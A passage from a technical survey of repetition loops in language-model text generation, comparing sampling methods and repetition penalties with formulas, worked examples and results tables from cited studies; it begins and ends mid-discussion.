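For this ideal predictor, the probability of another copy is 0.02% after one line, 0.5% after two identical lines, 91% after three, and 95% from then on. It rises steeply and then levels off, as it does in the language models. The same would happen with a line of random words, because a log can repeat meaningless codes.

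Words often repeat in real text, so a language model should assign a higher probability to repeats, at least of single words. *Know thy corpus!* (2020) describes Kenneth Church's finding that if a word tied to a topic has probability *p* of appearing in a text, the probability that it appears twice is about *p*/2, rather than *p*² as it would be if occurrences were independent. A word found in 1 text in 1,000 would therefore appear twice in about 1 in 2,000, instead of 1 in a million.

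Yan and colleagues tested whether using earlier repeats helps models in training. They trained small models to predict the last quarter of a passage from the first three quarters. Hiding the earlier words that recurred in the last quarter hurt the predictions more than hiding the same number of random words, so training reinforces the use of these repeats. Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

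People expect repeats less strongly than language models do, which makes them worse predictors when text does repeat. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, two to four times in a row, and asked them to guess certain words. GPT-2 Small did about as well as people the first time through. By the second time it was nearly perfect, while people improved only slowly. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) gives models' near-perfect memory for earlier words as one reason their predictions differ from people's.

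Xu and colleagues object that human writers avoid repeating a full sentence because it adds no information. That is a good reason not to start repeating, but it is little help in predicting what follows twenty identical lines. In a loop, greedy decoding chose the earlier copies, so they are weak evidence of what a human writer would do. The repeated words alone don't show whether the sampler picked them or they came from a real log. Predicting another copy can therefore be right when a model is reading text but harmful when it is writing.

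The models may still assign too high a probability to repeats. To find out, researchers would have to collect real texts with a given number of identical lines, count how often another copy follows, and compare that rate with the model's probability. The measurements on hand-repeated sentences don't include this comparison. Xu and colleagues did show that further training on artificially repeated sentences (a method called DITTO) made the probability fall with each copy instead of rise.

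### How the first repeat happens

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, studied how a model enters a loop, which hand-repeated text can't show because it starts with the loop already in place. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found where each loop began. They then replaced the first two tokens of the loop with other highly ranked candidates and let the model continue. The share of looping texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding, and from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling. New random draws could explain some of the fall under nucleus sampling, but the two changed tokens are the likely cause under greedy decoding. Many loops therefore depend on a choice at a single point in the text.

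Loops may start more gradually in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and talk at the same time. In one of them, PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate a loop became more frequent before the loop began. The researchers picked out that word after the loop had occurred, so the trend alone is weak evidence. In a second test, they avoided this problem by inserting the word "purple", which had not come up before. The more often they inserted it, the more often both models they tested said it over the next 20 seconds.

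Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared natural loops with planted ones. They collected loops that Pythia models had produced under greedy decoding after ordinary sentences. They then gave the same models only the repeated phrase, written out twice, which led to the same loop. Probabilities rose with each cycle in both cases, but they started low and climbed steeply in the planted loops, while in the natural loops they were already high in the first cycle. This is partly because the natural loops came from greedy decoding, which had picked every token in them as the most probable. But it also means that a model can assign a high probability to the first repeat before there is much repetition to reinforce it.

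## Comparisons of sampling methods on the same model

Self-reinforcement makes a repeated phrase more probable, but how often the model repeats it also depends on the sampling method. To compare methods, researchers generate many texts with each one, using the same model weights, and count the loops.

Holtzman and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, on GPT-2 Large. They prompted the model with up to 40 tokens from the start of web documents it had not seen in training, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted the texts that ended in a loop and measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) probability the model gives each token. Predictable text therefore has a low perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means an average probability of 50%, and a perplexity of 10 means 10%.

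| Method | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | Number out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | 14 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 3,683 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% | 1,447 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 11 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 39 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 443 |
| Top-k, *k* = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 14 |
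| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 18 |

With the same weights, nearly three in four texts ended in a loop under greedy decoding, compared with about one in 280 under nucleus sampling. Plain sampling, nucleus sampling and human text had only 11, 18 and 14 looping texts respectively, which is too few to rank them. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 while keeping *k* at 40 raised the number of loops from 39 to 443. Beam search produced fewer loops than greedy decoding, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams reduce looping mainly because they produce shorter texts.

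### Incoherence from unlikely tokens

Text from plain sampling contained loops about as rarely as human writing does, but it was the hardest to follow. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales included the made-up word "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability. The model gives these tokens too much probability in total, so plain sampling picks one of them too often.

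Even a small chance of sampling an unsuitable token at each step adds up over a long text. If that chance is 2%, the probability of avoiding such tokens for 200 steps is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Each odd token also makes further odd tokens more likely. The high perplexity of plain samples fits this explanation.

Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens less likely to be sampled, but Holtzman and colleagues found that loops became much more common at temperatures below 0.9. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* describes the same trade-off in later tests, which included a reasoning model. The text was repetitive at low temperatures and incoherent at high ones, and it made sense only in a narrow range between them.

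### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Top-k and nucleus sampling remove the tail instead of shrinking it. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It sorts all tokens from most to least probable.
2. It keeps the tokens at the top of the list. Top-k keeps the first *k*. Nucleus sampling adds up the probabilities from the top and stops as soon as the total reaches *p*.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
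4. It draws one token at random according to these new probabilities.

Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and *p* is 0.8. The running total is 0.5 after one token, 0.7 after two and 0.85 after three, so the nucleus contains three tokens. Dividing by 0.85 gives them probabilities of 58.8%, 23.5% and 17.6%. Top-k with *k* = 2 would keep only the first two tokens, at 71.4% and 28.6%.

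Holtzman and colleagues argue that no fixed *k* suits every step. When hundreds of words could reasonably come next, a small *k* makes the text bland. When only one or two words fit, a large *k* lets in bad candidates, and rescaling raises their probabilities. Nucleus sampling instead keeps fewer candidates when the model is more confident and more when it is less confident.

Nucleus sampling did only modestly better than top-k with a large *k*. With *k* = 640, top-k came about as close to human text on both measures in the table. Holtzman and colleagues also had people rate how typical 200 texts from each method seemed, with 20 raters per text. They combined the ratings with the model's probabilities into a score that is higher when a classifier finds it harder to tell the texts from human writing. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k with *k* = 640 scored 0.94, and plain sampling scored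 0.67. Truncated samplers would have scored close to zero because they give most tokens a probability of zero. For the rated texts, the researchers therefore mixed 10% of the full distribution back into these samplers, so their scores describe slightly different samplers from the ones in the table.

### Why cutting the tail works

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give a mathematical reason why removing unlikely tokens helps. Let *p*\*ᵢ be the true probability that token *i* comes next and *p̂*ᵢ the model's estimate. Suppose the model never underestimates a token by more than a factor of *e*^δ. Then

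$$\hat p_i \ge e^{-\delta}\,p^*_i \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat p_j \le 1-e^{-\delta} \ \text{ whenever } p^*_j = 0$$

If a token *j* could never come next, the true probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least *e*^−δ in total. That leaves at most 1 − *e*^−δ for *j*, so a sampler that keeps only tokens with a probability above 1 − *e*^−δ will never pick an impossible one.

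If every estimate is at least 95% of the true value, for example, the safe threshold is 5%. If some estimates can be as low as half the true value, the safe threshold rises to 50%, and the sampler would also discard most of the good words. The theorem shows why a cutoff helps, but it doesn't show that commonly used cutoffs are high enough.

Finlayson and colleagues traced some of the errors to the last layer of the network. This layer computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers that represents the text so far, so it can't produce every possible set of probabilities. This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck. They used it to design a sampler that can keep an unlikely but good token while dropping a likelier bad one, which no probability threshold can do. In pilot tests of open-ended writing with settings close to greedy decoding, the sampler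 beat threshold methods on automatic measures and human ratings.

This theory explains incoherence but not loops. Greedy decoding cuts every token but one, so it rarely picks an impossible word, yet it looped more than any other method in the comparison on GPT-2 Large.

### How truncation can trap a loop

Once a loop has started, removing unlikely tokens can prevent the model from leaving it. Suppose self-reinforcement has raised the probability of the next token in a repeated sentence to 0.99. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 then keeps only that token and rescales its probability to 1. Plain sampling would still have a 1% chance of leaving the loop at each token.

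Lee and colleagues give a formula for the chance of staying in a loop under nucleus sampling:

$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}$$

Here *a* is the total probability of the tokens in the nucleus that continue the loop, and *e* is the total for those that leave it. Suppose the loop token has a probability of 0.94 and the next most probable token, which would end the loop, has 0.02. Both are in the nucleus, so the chance of leaving is 0.02/0.96, or about 2%. When the loop token reaches 0.95, it is the only token in the nucleus, so *e* drops to zero and the sampler can't pick anything else.

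Chen and Wang call a step locked when truncation leaves the loop token as the only candidate. They calculated which steps would lock in 150 passages from their repetition test on eleven models. Under nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked at every step of the last ten copies. Under plain sampling, none were locked. Lowering the temperature before truncating makes locking more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a loop token with an original probability of 82.3% is enough to fill a nucleus of 0.9 by itself.

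Truncation was only part of the problem when the models wrote freely. Chen and Wang asked for tables, lists, logs and other structured text, and generated 360 outputs per model and setting, each up to 3,000 tokens long.

| Sampler | Qwen3-4B: loops lasting to the limit | Llama-3.1-8B: loops lasting to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' settings (temperature 0.6, with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
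| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation at a temperature of 0.6 restored every token that could end a loop, but most loops still lasted to the limit because the low temperature made those tokens so unlikely. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced looping much more, but its effect on task completion depended on the model. The average share of requested items that Llama produced fell from 66.1% under the developers' settings to 46.7%, while Qwen's rose from 34.0% to 40.1%.

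Nucleus sampling is better at preventing loops than at ending them. While several continuations are still plausible, sampling randomly among them makes the model less likely to repeat a phrase often enough to reinforce it. Once the phrase is nearly certain, nucleus sampling can remove the remaining alternatives.

### Typical sampling, min-p and contrastive search

Locally typical sampling, a later method, chooses candidate tokens by their surprisal, −log *p*. It ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy of the distribution, which is the average surprisal weighted by probability. It then keeps tokens from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to a chosen share.

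In the five-token example, the surprisals are 0.69, 1.61, 1.90, 2.30 and 3.00 (in natural logarithms), and the entropy is 1.33. The second token's surprisal is closest to the entropy, followed by the third's and then the first's. With a probability share of 0.3, typical sampling therefore keeps the second and third tokens and drops the most probable one. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found that with a share of 0.2, typical sampling dropped the top token at 8.8% of the recorded steps. Dropping the top token could interrupt a repeat early on. But when a loop token reaches 99% probability, the entropy is close to zero, so the loop token ranks first and fills the share by itself.

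*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) tested its method on story writing and summarisation, and reported quality similar to that of top-k and nucleus sampling, with less degenerate repetition. One of its sample stories from nucleus sampling mentions circles ten times in a short conversation but never settles into a repeated phrase, so loop detectors miss the problem.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduces min-p sampling, which sets a threshold relative to the most probable token. With a setting of 0.1, it keeps every token at least a tenth as probable as the top one. In one of the paper's examples, the model continues a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". At temperature 3, "light" has a probability of 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. The threshold is 3.44%, so min-p keeps "light" and "sunlight" and narrowly excludes "water",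 while nucleus sampling keeps all three and more.

Min-p can lock a loop, leaving only the token that continues it, earlier than nucleus sampling. If the loop token has a probability of 0.6 and no alternative exceeds 0.05, min-p at 0.1 removes every alternative, while nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps several. In Chen and Wang's calculations, min-p at 0.1 locked between 85% and 100% of the repeated passages.

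The table below shows each rule applied to the five-token example and to a loop in which one token has a probability of 0.99 and ten others have 0.001 each.

| Method and setting | Kept from 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | Kept inside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 0.5, 0.2 | loop token and one other |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 | loop token only |
| Typical, share 0.3 | 0.2, 0.15 | loop token only |
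| Min-p, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 | loop token only |

Top-k sampling with *k* of at least 2 always keeps at least one token that could break the repetition, but in this loop the chance of sampling such a token is only about 0.1% per token generated.

Contrastive search makes no random choices. Su, Lan and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*. It takes the *k* most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest score

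$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v) - \alpha \max_j \cos(h_v, h_j)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of candidate *v*, *h*ᵥ is the network's internal vector for it, and *h*ⱼ is the vector for an earlier token. The cosine measures how similar two vectors are, so a candidate loses points if it resembles something already in the text. The weight α sets how much this matters.

The penalty is limited because a cosine can't exceed 1. Suppose α is 0.6, a loop token has a probability of 0.99, and the best alternative has 0.002. The alternative wins only if its highest similarity to an earlier token is at least 0.66 lower than the loop token's. If most of a network's vectors point in nearly the same direction, such gaps are rare and the method behaves much like greedy decoding. Su and colleagues therefore also proposed a training method that spreads the vectors apart. They reported better results than earlier methods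 on three benchmarks in two languages, using automatic measures and human ratings. *Don't Repeat Yourself* notes that neither truncation nor contrastive methods directly target verbatim repetition.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model Mistral 7B scored as follows:

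| Temperature | Nucleus | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.09% | 35.18% |
| 1 | 27.67% | 30.86% |
| 1.5 | 0.68% | 18.42% |
| 2 | 0.00% | 6.21% |

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At temperature 2, min-p scored 26.34% and nucleus sampling 6.47%. Guessing would score 25%, so the gap suggests that min-p kept the answers readable, not that it preserved the model's reasoning. They also had 54 people rate stories by a Llama model for quality and diversity, and concluded that min-p did better than nucleus sampling.

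Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, dispute these conclusions. They found that the original paper had left out the human ratings for sampling without truncation, a third of the total. It had also pooled all settings, including a nucleus of 0.1 that gave stories with very little variety, into one statistical test. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve separate tests on the high-diversity settings. Five favoured min-p at the 5% level, but only one did after they corrected for the number of tests.

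They then used about 6,000 GPU-hours to test 18 models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried the same number of settings for each sampler and compared the best scores. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that nucleus sampling did better for the other three. With a different prompt format, min-p did best for two Gemma models.

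Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper after discussions with Schaeffer and Kazdan. They added the missing ratings and a second human study, which they say supports their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the second study differently because min-p led only in settings where scores were lower than the best scores in other settings. In the revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues also defend comparing samplers at the same temperature, since many users choose a temperature and keep it.

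The two sides are partly answering different questions. The GSM8K results favour min-p if the temperature must be 1.5, but show no general advantage for it if the user can choose the temperature. Neither side counted loops in its main tests, and Nguyen and colleagues found no clear difference between min-p and nucleus sampling at temperatures from 0 to 0.5, where loops are more likely.

Khanbayov and Kurban explain why such disputes are hard to settle. Most truncation methods keep the top of the same sorted list of tokens, so one method's candidates always include the other's. They could therefore run two samplers with the same random draws and get identical text until a draw picked a token that only one sampler allowed. On Qwen3-1.7B, min-p at 0.05 and nucleus sampling at 0.95 diverged on 73% of maths problems within 256 tokens, and on 93.5% within 1,024, but the accuracy gaps between samplers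 were small. With ordinary sampling and one answer per question from each method, detecting a difference of one percentage point would take roughly 15,000 to 24,000 questions, far more than any of their four benchmarks contains.

### Greedy decoding on newer models

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, says that greedy decoding often produces repetitive text but is still widely used, including in Google's tests of its Gemini models. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2023 that the repetition was less severe in newer models.

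Recent results suggest that the harm from greedy decoding depends on the kind of model. Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding on AIME maths problems and found loops in every reasoning model they tested. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests but not to write long reasoning first, looped less. Those in the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families barely looped, even though related reasoning models looped heavily. The researchers used a looser definition of a loop for the instruction-tuned models, which should have caught more loops. However, these models write shorter answers, which leave less room for a loop to develop.

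Greedy decoding can make a model write more without lowering the quality of its output. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested three of Google's Gemini 3 models on writing code for 3D objects at temperatures from 0 to 2. Temperature 2 gave the worst results for all three models, while for Flash and Pro the results at 0, 0.7 and 1 were too close to tell apart. But the Flash models wrote much longer reasoning at temperature 0. Flash Lite, the smallest model, used about 63,000 reasoning tokens per object when given a text description. Loops could explain this, but a token count doesn't show whether the reasoning repeated itself.

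Greedy decoding can also create a loop across several texts. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, the output usually settled within a few rounds on one sentence or a short cycle of near-paraphrases. With random sampling, the output took longer to start repeating. The finite-state argument explains these loops well because each round passes on only the latest sentence, although it failed to explain short loops within a text.

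Greedy decoding still harms some current models, mainly those that write long reasoning. Instruction-tuned models that give short answers seem less affected, but the evidence comes mostly from maths problems. The type of text also matters. Under the developers' settings, Chen and Wang found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs but in none of its prose.

### Different models under the same sampler

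Swapping samplers on GPT-2 Large cut the number of looping texts from 3,683 to 18. But the same sampler can give different results on different models. Chen and Wang ran Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-9B on the same structured prompts, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Phi-4-mini looped until the length limit in 119 of 360 outputs, while Gemma-2-9B did so in only one.

Gemma-2-9B had the highest odds of continuing a loop in Chen and Wang's repetition test, so weaker self-reinforcement doesn't explain its low loop rate. It probably loops less because it rarely starts repeating. With the sampler and prompts held fixed, how often it starts must depend on the probabilities it learned in training.

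## Tests of penalties on repeated words

Before the sampler picks the next token, a penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Even greedy decoding can then escape a loop, because the repeated token may no longer have the highest score.

### Dividing the logits

The best-known version comes from Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*. They wanted a nearly greedy sampler, because random sampling can spoil a correct answer. A good model ranks Canberra first as the capital of Australia, but plain sampling sometimes picks Melbourne. Greedy decoding gives Canberra, but it also produces loops. Their solution was to divide the logit of every token already generated by a penalty θ:

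$$p_i = \frac{\exp\left(u_i/(T\,\theta_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(u_j/(T\,\theta_j)\right)}, \qquad \theta_i = \begin{cases}\theta & \text{if token } i \text{ has appeared}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Keskar and colleagues recommended a penalty θ of about 1.2 with greedy decoding. They added that the method works only if the model's probabilities are reliable, since the penalty promotes whatever the model ranked next.

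Suppose a looping token has a logit of 5.0 and its closest rival, which has not appeared yet, has 4.5. A penalty of 1.2 lowers 5.0 to 4.17, so the two tokens change places. In general, a repeated token with a positive logit *u* loses its lead *g* over an unused rival if

$$g < u\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

Here the right-hand side is 0.83 and the lead is only 0.5. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) checked this condition at 48,919 positions in code written by the model StarCoder2-7B. The condition predicted with 99.9% balanced accuracy whether the top token would change.

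The penalty doesn't change the ranking here if the rival has appeared too, because the rival's logit then drops from 4.5 to 3.75 and stays behind. The penalty can also be too weak once a loop is established. If the loop token has a probability of 99% and its best rival 0.2%, the loop token's logit is higher by ln(0.99/0.002), or 6.2. If that logit is 20, a penalty of 1.2 lowers it by only 3.3, and breaking the loop would take a penalty of about 1.45. The penalty is also the same after fifty occurrences as after one, so it doesn't increase as the loop reinforces itself.

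### Negative logits

Dividing a negative logit by a penalty of θ = 1.2 moves it closer to zero, which makes the repeated token more likely. A logit of −5.0, for example, would rise to −4.17. The programmer Patrick von Platen reported this fault in Hugging Face's software library in 2019 and wrote the fix, which divides positive logits by θ and multiplies negative ones by it. The logit of −5.0 then falls to −6.0.

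With this fix the penalty never raises a repeated token's score, but its strength depends on where zero happens to lie. The softmax uses only the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The penalty's effect does change, as the example shows when all logits move down together:

| Change to all logits | Loop token | Unused rival | Loop token after a penalty of 1.2 | Greedy choice |
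|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.17 | rival |
| minus 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | loop token |
| minus 10 | −5.0 | −5.5 | −6.0 | rival |

Hollows ran five models twice under greedy decoding with a penalty of 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, depending on the model. Much of that difference arose because one changed token alters everything after it. In four of the five models, though, the two texts typically diverged within the first ten tokens. Models also differ in how high or low their logits are, so the same penalty can be mild on one model and severe on another.

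Applying the penalty to log-probabilities removes the dependence on the zero point. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the rule always multiplies, which raises the token's probability to the power θ before rescaling. But this hardly affects tokens whose probability is already close to 1. A penalty of 1.3 lowers 99% to 98.7% before rescaling, and it would take a penalty of more than 600 to bring that token below another at 0.2%. On four of seven models, Hollows found no setting up to 10 that suppressed repetition as much as the ordinary penalty did at 1.15.

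### Subtracting from the logits

Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logit, so the zero point doesn't matter. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula as

$$u_j' = u_j - c_j\,\alpha_{\text{freq}} - \mathbf{1}[c_j > 0]\,\alpha_{\text{pres}}$$

where *c*ⱼ is the number of times the sampler has already picked token *j*. The presence penalty applies once, and the frequency penalty grows with every use. OpenAI suggests values between 0.1 and 1, and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably lower the quality of the text.

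In the example with logits of 5.0 and 4.5, a presence penalty of 1 or a frequency penalty of 0.3 after two uses is enough to put the lower-scoring token ahead. When the lead is 6.2 instead of 0.5, a presence penalty of 2 is too small to change the order, and a frequency penalty of 0.3 takes 21 uses to do so.

The frequency penalty grows each time a token appears, so it can eventually overcome any fixed lead in that token's logit, but it also keeps growing for ordinary words and punctuation. After 1,000 commas, a penalty of 0.3 has subtracted 300 from the comma's logit. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in two reasoning models that could write up to 24,000 tokens per answer. With a frequency penalty of 0.3 and greedy decoding, QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty ruled it out, then began repeating another.

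The repetition penalty did better in the same tests but still left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures. Raising it didn't help. At a penalty of 1.5, between 62% and 87% of QwQ-32B's answers to the GPQA science questions degenerated into repetition, depending on the temperature. A likely reason is that a long answer soon uses most of the words it needs. Those words then all carry the same penalty, and most of the unpenalized tokens are unsuitable.

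### Penalising repeated strings

A loop repeats a sequence, so some methods penalise a token only when it would continue an earlier sequence. The strictest is n-gram blocking, which sets a token's logit to minus infinity if the token would complete a string of *n* tokens that has already appeared:

$$u_v' = -\infty \quad \text{if } (x_{t-n+2},\dots,x_t,v) \text{ occurs earlier in the text}$$

With *n* = 4, a text can contain "the South Crater is" only once. This makes long verbatim loops impossible, but it also prevents a second mention of any four-token name.

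DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises longer matches more heavily instead of banning them. Philipp Weidmann proposed it in 2024 for text-generation-webui, a program for running open models. For each candidate token, DRY finds the longest string at the end of the text that also occurred earlier and was followed by that token. If the string's length *n* is at least *L*, the candidate's logit becomes

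$$u_v' = u_v - \lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

In text-generation-webui, *DRY* defaults to β = 1.75 and *L* = 2, and the user sets λ. With λ = 1, the penalty is 1 for a match of two tokens, 5.4 for five and 88 for ten, so a repeated token that leads by 6.2 logits loses its lead once six tokens match. Matching stops at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which lets a script reuse its speakers' names and a list keep its layout.

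*Don't Repeat Yourself*, co-written by Weidmann, compares DRY with other methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often a chosen token extended an exact match with earlier text, and how many tokens the models produced without a loop.

| Method | Extends a match of 4 or more tokens | Extends a match of 8 or more tokens | Loop-free length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 6.9% | 100 |
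| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 4.7% | 137 |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | 6.4% | 99 |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | 5.6% | 135 |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 0% | 102 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 1.3% | 107 |
| Placebo | 12.1% | 6.9% | 88 |

The placebo changed the logits as often as DRY did but ignored matches, and it made almost no difference to the match rates. DRY's effect therefore comes from targeting repeated strings rather than from disturbing the text. However, the two match rates favour DRY because they count what it penalises. The repetition and frequency penalties did better than DRY on loop-free length. DRY also removed about half of the repetition that some prompts called for, such as refrains in songs, although n-gram blocking removed more.

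On Llama-3-70B, n-gram blocking lowered scores by nearly one point on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality, and by at least ten percentage points on both a knowledge test and the GSM8K maths problems. With DRY, scores were about the same as with no penalty.

The LZ penalty of Ginart and colleagues borrows from the compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. That method shortens a text by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier copy. The penalty calculates how much each candidate would add to the compressed length of the recent text, and adds α times this amount to the candidate's logit:

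$$\Delta = \begin{cases}\log_2 |V| & \text{if the token is not in the recent text}\\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if it is there but extends no match}\\ \log_2\left(1+\frac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right)-1 & \text{if it extends a match}\end{cases}$$

Here |*V*| is the vocabulary size, δ is how many tokens back the candidate last appeared, and *l* and *d* are the length and distance of the match. For a match 500 tokens back, Δ falls from about 0 when one token matches to −0.87 when ten match. Δ never falls below −1. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token that doesn't appear in the last 512 tokens gets a Δ of about +17.

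Ginart and colleagues set α to 0.15, so the method can change the gap between two tokens by at most 18 × 0.15, or 2.7, which is too little to overturn a lead of 6.2. Yet it removed practically all loops from both reasoning models at every temperature, including zero, without lowering their scores. It probably prevents loops by acting early, before self-reinforcement has made the loop token nearly certain. That would fit an experiment in which Lee and colleagues prevented many loops by replacing only two tokens where each loop began. The method may do worse when a user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times.

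### Damage to code and stock phrases

A penalty on single tokens lowers the scores not only of tokens in a loop but also of names, keywords and function words, which have to recur in any long text. One remedy is to exempt some tokens, as the story-writing program NovelAI does with its *Repetition Penalty Whitelist*, which includes "the", "and", "his", commas and digits.

Computer formats depend even more on repetition. JSON, a common format for exchanging data, needs the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON to 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. Most of the outputs that were still valid at 1.3 had very little required content. A penalty of 1.1 is the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer. On a test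 of short programming problems, even that penalty cut the share solved from 59% to 47%.

Lazaridis and colleagues found that penalties of 1.15 or more reduced looping in several cases with the Gemma 4 models. To check for side effects, they asked E4B, one of the two smaller models, for a long Rust program, with 30 random seeds per setting. With no penalty, all 30 runs finished. At 1.15, all but one finished, and in that one the model was still writing sound code when it reached the 4,096-token limit. At 1.30, the model reached the limit in 22 of the 30 runs, and at least 20 of these contained invented names or broken syntax.

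In one run the model replaced `writeln!`, a standard Rust command for printing a line, with `writable!`, which doesn't exist. The program needed the real command many times, but the penalty had lowered its score after the first use. Ordinary phrases changed in the same way, and at a penalty of 1.30, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus".

The 31B model, the largest of the four, finished all 30 runs at every setting. This may be because it gives the correct token a larger probability margin over the alternatives, but Lazaridis and colleagues did not measure this. They used only one Rust prompt, so a penalty of 1.15 may not be safe for other code.

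### A penalty based on expected counts

Fan, Ma and Li (2027), in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty*, try to spare normal repetition by comparing a token's count with its usual frequency. Suppose a token makes up a share *p* of ordinary text and has appeared *m* times in the last *n* tokens. They multiply its probability by

$$R = \frac{f(m,n,p)}{f(np,n,p)}, \qquad f(m,n,p) = \frac{p}{p + \frac{m+1}{n+1-m}(1-p)}$$

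For a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, *f* is the chance of *m* + 1 heads in *n* + 1 tosses, given that the number of heads is either *m* or *m* + 1. A token that has appeared as often as expected, *np* times, has an *R* of 1 and keeps its probability. If a word that normally makes up 1% of text has appeared 10 times in 100 tokens, *f* is 0.077, compared with 0.336 at the expected count of one, so *R* is 0.23. An *R* of 0.23 would cut a loop token's probability from 99% to 23%. Greedy decoding would still pick it if ten alternatives shared the rest equally, at 7.7% each.

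Coin tosses are a doubtful model of text. They are independent, so ten heads don't make another head less likely. *R* therefore pushes word counts back towards their average but doesn't forecast the next word. Given Church's finding about topic words, ten mentions of a name in 100 words may be normal.

Fan and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia text for 12,000 steps, until its output for a given prompt barely varied, and then for 3,000 more steps with or without the correction. At the last check, 7.3% of two-token strings were repeats without the correction, 3.7% when it applied only to tokens with unusually high counts, and none when it applied to all tokens. The average longest run of a single token fell from 6.5 to 1.

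This is weak evidence for the formula as a remedy for ordinary loops. The researchers had caused the collapse themselves, and they used one dataset, one random seed and four prompts, with 128 new tokens each. They didn't compare the method with an ordinary repetition penalty or have people rate the text. The correction to each token's logit also built up only during training and was then fixed. When the model wrote text, it applied this correction without counting words, so the test doesn't show how the penalty would respond to a loop in progress.

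### Failures that change form under a penalty

Lazaridis and colleagues also tested the two largest Gemma 4 models with higher limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens on three list prompts that often caused loops. The table shows how 48 runs of each unedited model ended at each setting.

| Model and penalty | Exact loop | List stuck on one answer | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
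| 26B, none | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, 1.15 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| 31B, none | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
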